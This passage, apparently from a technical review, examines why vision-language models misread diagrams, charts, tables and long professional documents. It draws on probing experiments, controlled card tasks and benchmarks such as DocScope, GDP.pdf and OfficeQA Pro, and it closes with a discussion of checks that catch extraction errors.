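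Yoshida and colleagues also asked the model the questions in words. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after they trained the model on 4,900 such questions.

| Question | Guessing | Before training | Language part trained | Both parts trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color of a box | 12.5% | 95.5% | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| Number of arrows leaving a box | 20.0% | 40.6% | 66.0% | 68.3% |
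| Are two boxes connected? | 50.0% | 81.2% | 86.1% | 87.8% |
| Direction of an arrow | 50.0% | 53.9% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| Is there a two-step path? | 50.0% | 55.9% | 59.1% | 68.0% |

Before training, the model was little better than chance at identifying an arrow's direction, although probes could read the direction from its hidden states. Training only the language part raised the score by 17 points, while the probes' results barely changed. Yoshida and colleagues infer that the information was already there and that the model learned to use it through training. This inference is less convincing for two-step paths, where most of the gain also required training the image encoder.

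The wording of the question may account for part of the gap. The model had to call the direction "forward" or "backward," so it needed to know that "forward" meant from the first box named to the second. Training would teach the model that convention along with anything else it learned. In a second experiment on flowcharts, the model scored 50.0% on direction, which is what it would get by giving the same reply every time. Asking "Does the arrow point to A or to B?" would have been a fairer test.

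To check whether the model uses the information the probes read, the researchers overwrote hidden states with an average at the squares where a probe had succeeded, then did the same at an equal number of random squares. Accuracy on box shape fell by up to 56 points more than it did with random squares. The test was uninformative for arrow direction because the model was already close to guessing. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the model uses the signals behind questions it answers well, but no evidence about arrow direction, the signal it supposedly fails to use.

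The flowchart experiment gave partly different results. The probes could detect every property, including arrow direction, in the image encoder. In the language part, the signal for direction appeared in the middle layers and faded before the last one. However, the test images for direction were all variants of a single flowchart. The software that draws Mermaid diagrams also places the boxes automatically, so reversing an arrow may have shifted other parts of the image, and a probe could have detected that shift rather than the arrowhead.

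Three other small models also scored about 50% on direction in the plain diagrams. Yoshida and colleagues searched the public training data of one of them, LLaVA-1.5, for descriptions of which way an arrow points. They found such descriptions in 0.03% of the examples from the first stage of training and 0.10% from the second. A model trained on so few of these descriptions might well detect an arrowhead and still be unable to describe it.

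### Every connection right, the route wrong

*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (Dai, Wang and Xie, 2026) uses a route-finding task that removes the need to follow lines. Each connection is printed on its own card with its start, end and cost. The model sees a grid of cards and has to give the cheapest route from A to H without writing out any reasoning. The researchers also showed the model each card alone and asked it to report the card's contents.

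All four models in this experiment read every card correctly in all 400 graphs of each size, but their accuracy on the routes was much lower.

| Model | 4 cards | 8 cards | 12 cards | 16 cards | 16 cards, as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.3% | 84.5% | 47.0% | 40.5% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.8% | 81.3% | 53.3% | 42.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 98.0% | 81.0% | 53.0% | 39.0% | 27.8% |
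| Gemma-3-4B | 94.0% | 48.3% | 23.0% | 13.3% | 43.0% |

The cheapest route always has three connections, so the larger graphs add only irrelevant cards. Each of those cards costs more than the whole correct route, so a model could have solved every graph by picking the three cheapest cards. Dai and colleagues report the same gap in a stricter version without this clue.

The last column shows the results when the models received the facts as text. Gemma-3-12B's error rate fell from 59.5% to 28.8%, so about half of its errors depended on the facts being in a picture, even though it had read every card correctly in isolation. It probably had trouble finding or reading cards when 16 were in one image. The paper's title therefore overstates what information such a model had available. Text made little difference to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score, so these two models failed mainly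 for other reasons.

### Ruling out reading and finding

A second task allowed tighter controls. The model sees up to eight cards, each showing an item's cost, weight, color, type and compatible items, and must choose three items that stay within two budgets and satisfy the other rules. With eight items, only one of the 56 possible choices is valid. Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly in isolation but made the valid choice only 19.8% of the time, or 33.5% with text.

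To test whether crowding caused the errors, Dai and colleagues asked about each card while showing the whole grid. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every question correctly for 362 of the 400 eight-item grids, but made a valid choice in only 5.8% of those 362. Gemma-3-4B read all eight cards correctly in only 142 grids, so crowding harmed its reading.

Another control tested whether the model could find items without having to choose them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B received a distinguishing detail, such as the cost, for each of the three correct items and had to name them. It got all three right 97.5% of the time, compared with 12.3% when it had to choose the items itself. It could evidently find cards in the grid and report them in the required format.

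The researchers then applied one group of rules at a time. This makes the task easier because there are fewer rules to check and more choices count as valid. The guessing rates below are calculated from the researchers' counts of valid choices.

| Rules that apply | Valid choices out of 56, on average | Guessing | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color and type | 36.3 | 65% | 95% |
| Cost and weight | 14.9 | 27% | 50% |
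| Compatibility | 3.4 | 6% | 30% |
| All | 1 | 2% | 13% |

If Qwen2.5-VL-7B's success on each group of rules were independent of the others, it would satisfy all of them about 14% of the time, close to its actual 13%. Its trouble adding up costs and checking compatibility can therefore explain its low score, without any extra difficulty in combining different kinds of rules. The same calculation for Gemma-3-12B gives 26%, well above its actual 14%, so that model does seem to have extra difficulty when all the rules apply together. The calculation is rough, since a model may pick different items under each set of rules.

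Dai and colleagues also examined the hidden states of some of the models. They made one wrong item look attractive by giving it a low cost and the right color, and kept the cases where this turned a correct answer into a wrong one. They then copied hidden states from the original version into the altered one, one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with four items, this restored a valid answer in 96% of cases at the first layer and 88% about two thirds of the way through the network, but only 3% at the next layer tested, about three quarters of the way through. By then, the information that determines the answer had apparently moved out of the hidden states of the prompt.

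### Giving the model room to work

These models had to name the items immediately. When Qwen3-VL-8B could write out its reasoning first, its share of valid answers on 195 eight-item grids rose from 5.6% to 48.2%. Reasoning also removed most of GPT-5.4's errors on crowded tables.

In Dai and colleagues' test, the model still failed 52% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, but most of these failures were missing answers rather than wrong choices. Only 104 of the 195 replies contained an answer that the scoring program could read, and 94 replies were valid. If a valid reply had to be readable, the model was right in nine out of ten cases where it gave a usable answer, though the grids it finished may have been the easier ones. These counts cast doubt on Dai and colleagues' view that the failures show a sizable gap remaining after step-by-step reasoning.

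In another experiment, the models copied all the cards from the grid into JSON, and a program searched the copy for a valid choice. With eight items, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's success rate rose from 11.8% to 96.8% and Gemma-3-12B's from 14.0% to 89.5%. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B made the copy and then chose the items itself, it scored 10.5%, so the copy helped only when the program did the search.

Gemma-3-12B got these results although only 61.5% of its copies were correct in every detail, because many of the errors were in items that didn't matter. Gemma-3-4B fell to 0.5% because 1,151 of its 1,200 copies left out at least one card, always stopping before the output limit. Other models make the same kind of omission on long tables, but here it occurred with eight cards or fewer.

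### Page, region, fact and answer

*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested each step separately on 273 real documents averaging 51 pages. For each of 1,124 questions, the model had to list the pages containing the evidence, mark the relevant regions, state the facts it took from them and give an answer. Human annotators supplied the ground truth for every step. *DocScope* scored regions and facts only on pages the model had correctly identified, so a missed page didn't also lower the later scores.

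| Model | Pages, F1 | Regions, F1 | Facts consistent with the page | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.6% | 39.7% | 68.7% | 78.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.0% | 42.9% | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.1% | 28.8% | 61.3% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 57.4% | 59.4% | 62.7% |
| Ministral3-8B | 53.0% | 14.6% | 44.4% | 36.2% |

The strongest models find most of the pages. All the models mark regions badly, but this affects their answers less than you would expect from their scores. GPT-5.4 marks regions best but answers fewer questions correctly than Gemini, Claude or the much smaller Qwen model.

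Feng and colleagues report that GPT-5.4, the best model on this measure, backed only 29% of its correct answers with complete pages, regions and facts. For Gemini the share was 14%. In many of the other cases, only the regions were wrong. When regions are not counted, the shares are 57% for GPT-5.4, 58% for Gemini and 61% for Claude Opus 4.7. About four in ten correct answers still lack adequate support, which is a problem for anyone who has to check them.

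To find the main obstacle, one experiment gave four models the correct pages, then also the correct regions, and finally the facts themselves. Without this help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered about 70% of the questions correctly. The correct pages alone added 4 points, the regions added little, and the facts brought it to 92%. Qwen3-VL-235B gained almost 12 points from the pages, so finding them is a bigger problem for some models than for others. Ministral3-8B reached 79% with the facts, more than twice its score without help.

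Feng and colleagues conclude that extracting facts is the main bottleneck, and their check of nearly 200 errors supports this. When a model had found the evidence but stated the wrong fact, 76.5% of the errors came from misreading a table, chart or piece of text.

Some of the improvement may still come from help with locating the relevant figures. The models received the regions as coordinates in the prompt, not as enlarged crops, and may have made little use of them. A list of facts also identifies which of the many figures on a page are relevant. In two examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had the correct page but marked a single, wrong row of a table. On the full document, they had drawn larger boxes that happened to include the right row. An experiment with cropped regions would help distinguish misreading a figure from picking the wrong row.

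Models also answered fewer questions correctly when the relevant pages were far apart or scattered over several parts of the document. Whether the evidence came early or late had no clear effect, which fits the inconclusive results on chart position in SynthDocBench. The questions with scattered evidence may have been harder for other reasons, since the researchers didn't vary the placement of the same evidence.

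### Text from a separate OCR program

If models fail because they misread print, a specialized OCR program should help. *DISCO* (Benkirane, Asenov and colleagues, 2026) compared models that read page images directly with pipelines in which OCR software extracts the text and a language model answers from it. The table gives the share of answers that contained the expected text for each approach's best combination of models and prompts.

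| Documents | OCR, then a language model | Directly from the image |
|---|---|---|
| Single pages (DocVQA) | 87.6% | 90.8% |
| Infographics | 75.4% | 78.5% |
| Multi-page documents (DUDE) | 56.2% | 49.8% |

OCR helps on the multi-page documents but slightly hurts on the others, where the extracted text loses the layout. Benkirane and colleagues therefore recommend it for long documents. But the OCR pipeline's six-point lead comes from only 404 questions, and the scoring favors long answers, which are more likely to contain the expected text. With the prompt that produced the 56.2%, none of the pipeline's answers matched exactly. Averaged over all prompts, its lead shrinks to two points, and direct reading has more exact matches (22% against 19%).

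The choice of OCR program can matter more than the choice between the two approaches. On infographics, the pipeline scored 75% with Microsoft's Azure software and 37% with Mistral's. The VLMs tested were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results are also of little use for judging the large models of late 2026. The results are weak evidence that misread text is the main problem in multi-page documents.

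### Tools that measure a chart

Giving the model measuring tools produced a clearer gain. *ChartAgent* (Srishankar, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o tools for locating axis marks, isolating bars, separating pie slices and calculating a value from a position. After each step, the model receives a picture of the result, for example with the slices colored in. If something looks wrong, such as a bar with a negative height, it can change the settings or try another tool, for up to 15 rounds. Charts with printed values skip most of this process and go straight to GPT-4o.

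On the ChartBench charts without printed values, the system answered 60.8% of the questions correctly, counting numbers within 5% as correct. The best competing model, Qwen2-VL, scored 43.5%, and GPT-4o without the tools can't have scored higher. GPT-4o's basic weakness on these charts is therefore visual: it measures positions poorly. The system also gave GPT-4o worked examples for the type of chart, which may have contributed to the improvement. On a second collection, ChartX, the system led GPT-4o by less than three points across all charts.

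Newer models still benefit from such tools, as Claude Fable 5.1 did on Chartography.

### Outlines of a noisy flowchart

The outline images that Dou and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-32B come from Canny edge detection, a standard method. It smooths the picture, calculates how sharply brightness changes at each pixel and keeps only thin, continuous lines where the change is strong. This removes colors, shading and most of the background.

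The gain of about 17 points came almost entirely from the industrial charts, which had 1.7 times as much background noise as the artificial ones, and it was as large for boxes as for connections. This suggests that the difficulty is in seeing the marks rather than in working out which boxes the arrows join. But the comparison condition had only one image, so some of the gain might come from seeing the chart twice. Sending two copies of the original would test this.

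### Why the designs blame different steps

The experiments by Dai and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues complement each other, although their conclusions seem opposed. In the card task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 12% to 97% when it only had to read the cards and a program combined the facts. In DocScope, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from about 70% to 92% when people extracted the facts and the model only had to combine them. The cards have clean print but require a search through 56 choices. The reports have crowded pages, and many of their questions need little calculation once the facts are known. The step that fails most often therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

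The designs also measure different things. Asking about a single card directs the model to it, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model would have picked out that card while solving the larger problem. A probe instead examines the hidden states that the model computes while answering the actual question, but a probe is a trained classifier and may extract information that the model never uses. Giving the model help measures how much a change improves the result, though most kinds of help do several things at once.

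The distinction matters to users because the remedies differ. Asking a model to reason longer about the route through a flowchart can help if it has read the arrows correctly, but a sharper image or a crop is more promising if it has misread one. The model can also list all the arrows and leave a program to trace the routes, though the program will follow any wrong arrow in the list. Staged extraction of diagrams similarly separates reading the parts from combining them, and its mixed results suggest that whether it helps also depends on the model.

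Probes require access to a model's hidden states, so outside researchers can use them only on models with open weights. Yoshida and colleagues probed models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Dai and colleagues copied hidden states in models of up to 12 billion, and even their tests without internal access stopped at 32 billion. The results may not carry over to the largest models. For example, direction hardly affected GPT-5.6 on the map routes of Knossos, so it doesn't seem to share the small models' difficulty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private, so outsiders must test the steps separately or add help, and infer the cause of errors from the answers.

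## Results on professional documents

Questions people ask at work usually combine the difficulties that controlled experiments try to separate. An insurance adjuster deciding whether a policy covers a crash has to find the right clause in a long file, read it correctly and know that an exclusion many pages later can override it.

### A hundred questions from ten fields

In *GDP.pdf*, Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) collected 100 such questions in ten fields, including finance, law, construction and healthcare. They work at Surge AI, which also made Chartography. Surge AI says the contributors include a cardiologist with 25 years of clinical experience and a vice president at Morgan Stanley. The documents are the ones the contributors use: benefits packets, leases, datasheets, dosage tables, floor plans and scanned property deeds with later amendments.

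Each contributor supplied a PDF, a question they might ask at work, and the answer. Several frontier models then tried the question, and it stayed in the test only if at least two of them gave a wrong answer, missed the decisive evidence or invented a claim. The team rejected ambiguously worded questions and those a model could answer from general knowledge. A few of the remaining questions are about information the PDF doesn't contain, and the model has to point that out.

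Garre and colleagues found that length is a poor predictor of difficulty, since several of the hardest questions are one line long and are about a single table or figure. They don't report scores by page count.

For each question, the expert wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria. *GDP.pdf and the Retrieval Layer* (Sid and Ritvik, 2026) counts 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per question. Gemini 3.5 Flash judges each criterion separately, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them.

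### Ten criteria out of eleven

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ran the test itself, and its *GDP.pdf Benchmark* includes an example of how strict the scoring is. The question was which subtypes of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a group of connective-tissue disorders, are associated with mutations in the gene TNXB. Gemini 3.5 Flash named the right subtype, its inheritance and its typical signs, and met 10 of the 11 criteria. But it also listed a related condition as a separate subtype, so the answer failed.

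If a model met each of a question's 13 criteria 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 13, and so pass, on 34% of questions. At 98%, it would pass 77%. Real models probably miss several criteria at once when they misread a key table, so a model that passes a third of the questions may meet well under 92% of the criteria. The paper's leaderboard reports only the share of answers that pass, so a near miss counts the same as a useless answer.

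Strict scoring suits some of the questions. One asks for the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave. A footnote changes Mastercard's date and removes it from the first five, but most models ignored the footnote. A list with four correct names would score well on most measures even though it is wrong.

On Surge AI's *GDP.pdf* benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol led 17 models in July 2026 with 30.7%, and three models scored only 2%. By late November, GPT-6.1 Sol led the leaderboard with 35.0%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 34.2%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%, two points less than its predecessor. In a separate run by Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Neon scored highest, with 33.4%.

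The screening kept only questions that strong models had already failed, and Garre and colleagues warn that the scores don't measure professional document work in general.

### What goes wrong

The most common error was reading the wrong cell, row or column, especially in tables with merged cells or stacked headers. One question was about how the cost of a benefits plan changes when an employee adds a dependent. The change depends on the employee's length of service. One model picked the wrong length-of-service band, and another picked the right band but gave figures that don't appear in it.

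On a datasheet, models found the right plot but gave values far outside the range of its curves. On a floor plan, they miscounted windows because they didn't connect the window list on one page with the labels on the next. In a hail-damage claim described by Surge AI, models placed a house inside the storm's hail zone although the map showed it outside. They also missed visible damage in the photos, and they presented their conclusions in a neatly formatted table.

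Other failures had little to do with visual perception. One insurance question involves a crash with a motor home that someone lives in. Models correctly read the clause that grants coverage but missed the exclusion for vehicles used as a residence. Every model recommended a common type of drill bit for a titanium pipe, although the document advises against it. In a property valuation, every model in the first round took the word "PENDING" to mean that three sale prices were in doubt, but the word was in the registration date column and had no bearing on the prices.

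### How much of the failure is visual?

Garre and colleagues don't count the errors of each kind, and they write that most can't be cleanly classified as perception or reasoning. A related test on spreadsheets gives a rough idea of how much perception matters, because software can read the exact contents of a cell, so small print and faint lines hardly matter. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) gave models 70 workplace requests about workbooks, written by professionals in 13 fields, and graded the answers just as strictly. The table gives the scores on Surge AI's leaderboards in late November.

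| Model | PDFs | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31.4% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27.6% | 23.1% |

Five of these six models do no better when the cells are readable. Much of the difficulty is therefore probably in finding the relevant evidence, using all of it and leaving out irrelevant material. The comparison is rough because the spreadsheet requests are different tasks, the files average about 31,000 filled cells and the models work with tools.

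Between July and November, the best Chartography score rose from 45% to more than 70%, while the best score on GDP.pdf rose by four points. Only some GDP.pdf questions depend on a chart, and a model that reads the chart correctly still gets the question wrong if it misses a footnote.

### Treasury records, with and without parsing

*OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) tests tasks with more steps. Its 133 questions draw on 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins, published since 1939 and full of dense tables. The issues before 1996 are scans, and the researchers removed any text layer from the PDFs. A typical question asks for the slope of a line fitted to income tax receipts from 1929 to 1942. The answer must match exactly, so 543.1 million is wrong if the correct figure is 543 million. Only 3% of the questions require reading a chart.

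The researchers work at Databricks, a data software company that sells a parser for turning pages into structured text. They gave coding agents either the original PDFs or the parser's output, and either the whole collection or just the pages needed for the answer.

| Agent's model | All pages, PDF | All pages, parsed | Right pages, PDF | Right pages, parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 54.1% | 60.9% | 66.9% |
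| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 56.4% | 54.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1% | 29.3% | 39.1% | 46.6% |

The abstract reports an average relative gain of 16.1% from parsing, which matches the gain for agents that received the right pages. Agents that had to search the whole collection had an average relative gain of 44%.

The paper reports that the agents relied on OCR programs and other tools rather than the models' own ability to read images, so these results partly measure that software. A second experiment tested the models more directly, without agents. When they received the right pages in a single request, parsing raised GPT-5.4's score from 57.1% to 65.4%, Gemini's from 52.6% to 56.4% and Opus's from 36.1% to 57.1%. Opus may have gained so much partly because it sometimes reached its output limit before it could answer. That happened in about 80% of its attempts in another setting, where it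 had to search the web for the figures.

Parsing also introduces errors. In one table of monthly government spending, the parser got the cells for May 1942 and July 1941 wrong. But once the agents had parsed text of the right pages, most of their remaining errors came from rounding too early or using the wrong formula.

Agents also often stopped at the first plausible figure, even when told to use the most recently published one. The Treasury revises its statistics, so the same month can have one value in September's bulletin and another in December's.

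People don't necessarily do better than agents on this test. Three annotators who had helped write the questions tried 30 that were new to them, including some easier ones. Given the whole collection, they got 35% right, against an average of 50% for the agents working from PDFs. They could read the pages, but often picked a figure for a slightly different category of debt or made typing errors.

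### Newer scores on Treasury records

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scores 50% on OfficeQA Pro and makes 46% fewer errors than GPT-5.4. An increase from the 36.1% in the table to 50% would mean only 22% fewer errors, so the two claims probably come from different set-ups. Agentpedia, summarizing Anthropic's figures from June 2026, gives 57.9% for Claude Fable 5.

In mid-2026, Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* presented 90 new questions on 120,000 pages of federal accounts from 1793 to 2024. Each requires evidence from an average of 6.7 documents, compared with about two in the first version. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.3% in OpenAI's coding agent, and Fable 5 scored about 45% in Anthropic's. In Databricks' own agent, which works from parsed pages, Fable 5 scored 14 points higher and cost about a ninth as much. Databricks changed the parsing and the agent at the same time, so we can't attribute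 the gain to parsing alone. Misread pages and superseded figures remained among the main causes of error.

### French fund documents

*When Tables Go Crazy* (Mouilleron, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 1,204 questions about French investment documents. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 drafted the questions, and a financial data specialist rewrote or removed three quarters of the drafts. The models received a relevant excerpt rather than a whole prospectus. The last two columns below show results for series of related questions, where the conversation included either the correct earlier answers or the model's own.

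| Model | Text | Tables | Charts | Series, correct earlier answers | Series, own earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 89.8% | 85.8% | 61.7% | 86.2% | 58.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 89.0% | 85.0% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 49.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.0% | 85.8% | 46.1% | 70.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.4% | 80.0% | 45.3% | 73.8% | 52.3% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 87.8% | 71.7% | 46.1% | 70.8% | 46.2% |
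| Pixtral-12B | 88.4% | 51.7% | 34.4% | 63.1% | 52.3% |

The models perform similarly on text but differ widely on tables. They do poorly on charts, which fits the other evidence on charts without printed values.

In one conversation, the user asks what the maximum entry fee is on a €25,000 investment in one share class, then how the fee would differ for another. A model that gets the first fee wrong will probably get the difference wrong too. Mouilleron and colleagues conclude that early mistakes cause errors in later answers and that larger models are no less prone to this.

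The drop is large, but its cause is less certain. Supplying the correct earlier answers removes a misleading number from the conversation, but it also does part of the next calculation. Asking each question in a fresh conversation, with all its details included, would show whether the drop comes from the model's earlier mistakes or from its inability to do the longer calculation. The models also had to answer these arithmetic questions without explaining their work, and they might correct an earlier mistake if allowed to reason step by step. The best and worst scores in the last column are eight questions apart, and the 65 questions in this part are too few to establish that size makes no difference.

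### Asking the same question again

A company that processes thousands of files needs to know whether a model that reads a lease correctly once will do so every time. Garre and colleagues average their scores over five runs, which doesn't show what a model can be counted on to get right every time, although they present the scores that way. On a test of 100 questions, a model could average 35% by passing the same 35 questions in every run, or by having a 70% chance of passing each of 50 questions and no chance on the other 50. In the second case, it would pass only about eight questions in all five runs.

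The paper doesn't report which questions a model passed every time, and the number of runs is unclear. Five runs of 100 questions can only produce scores in multiples of 0.2%, but the three GPT-5.6 models scored 30.7%, 24.7% and 22.7%, which three runs could produce.

Average scores seem fairly stable. In Anthropic's table from June, reproduced by Vellum, GPT-5.5 scored 24.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 22.5%, each within two points of Surge AI's result. But two runs with the same average can differ on many individual answers.

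Opsahl-Ong and colleagues ran an agent several times and took its most common answer. The gains were modest, and smaller for the better agents. Voting corrects an error only if the right answer is the most common one, so repetition evidently helped little on most of the questions these agents failed.

### A wrong number in the right format

Suppose the analyst's table lists 2025 revenue of 412 million for Europe and 268 million for Asia, with a printed total of 680 million. The model writes 286 for Asia. The output is valid JSON, so the company's software loads it, and nothing warns the reader that Asia's revenue is 18 million too high.

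Adding up the column reveals the error, because 412 and 286 make 698, but counting the rows does not. The two checks detect different errors, and some errors pass both.

| Error | Row count | Column total |
|---|---|---|
| 268 read as 286 | Missed | Caught |
| Asia's row left out | Caught | Caught |
| A row with no figures left out | Caught | Missed |
| Europe's and Asia's figures swapped | Missed | Missed |
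| Headings 2025 and 2024 swapped | Missed | Missed |
| 268 read as 286 and the total written as 698 | Missed | Missed |
| All figures copied from a report that a later one corrected | Missed | Missed |

The sixth error can occur if the model calculates the total instead of copying it. Taking the total from another page, such as the income statement, guards against that. Comparing the 2024 column with last year's report would expose swapped headings. To catch superseded figures, someone has to check for a later edition, because every column in the old one still adds up.

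A second extraction by a different model should catch most swaps and misread digits, since two models seldom make the same mistake in the same cell. It is less likely to catch errors that models share, such as those involving the drill bits and the pending sales. Values estimated from a chart usually have no printed total to check against.

A person can also compare a sample of cells with the page, but if one cell in a thousand is wrong, checking 100 random cells has only about a 10% chance of finding an error. Checking a column total covers every figure in the column.
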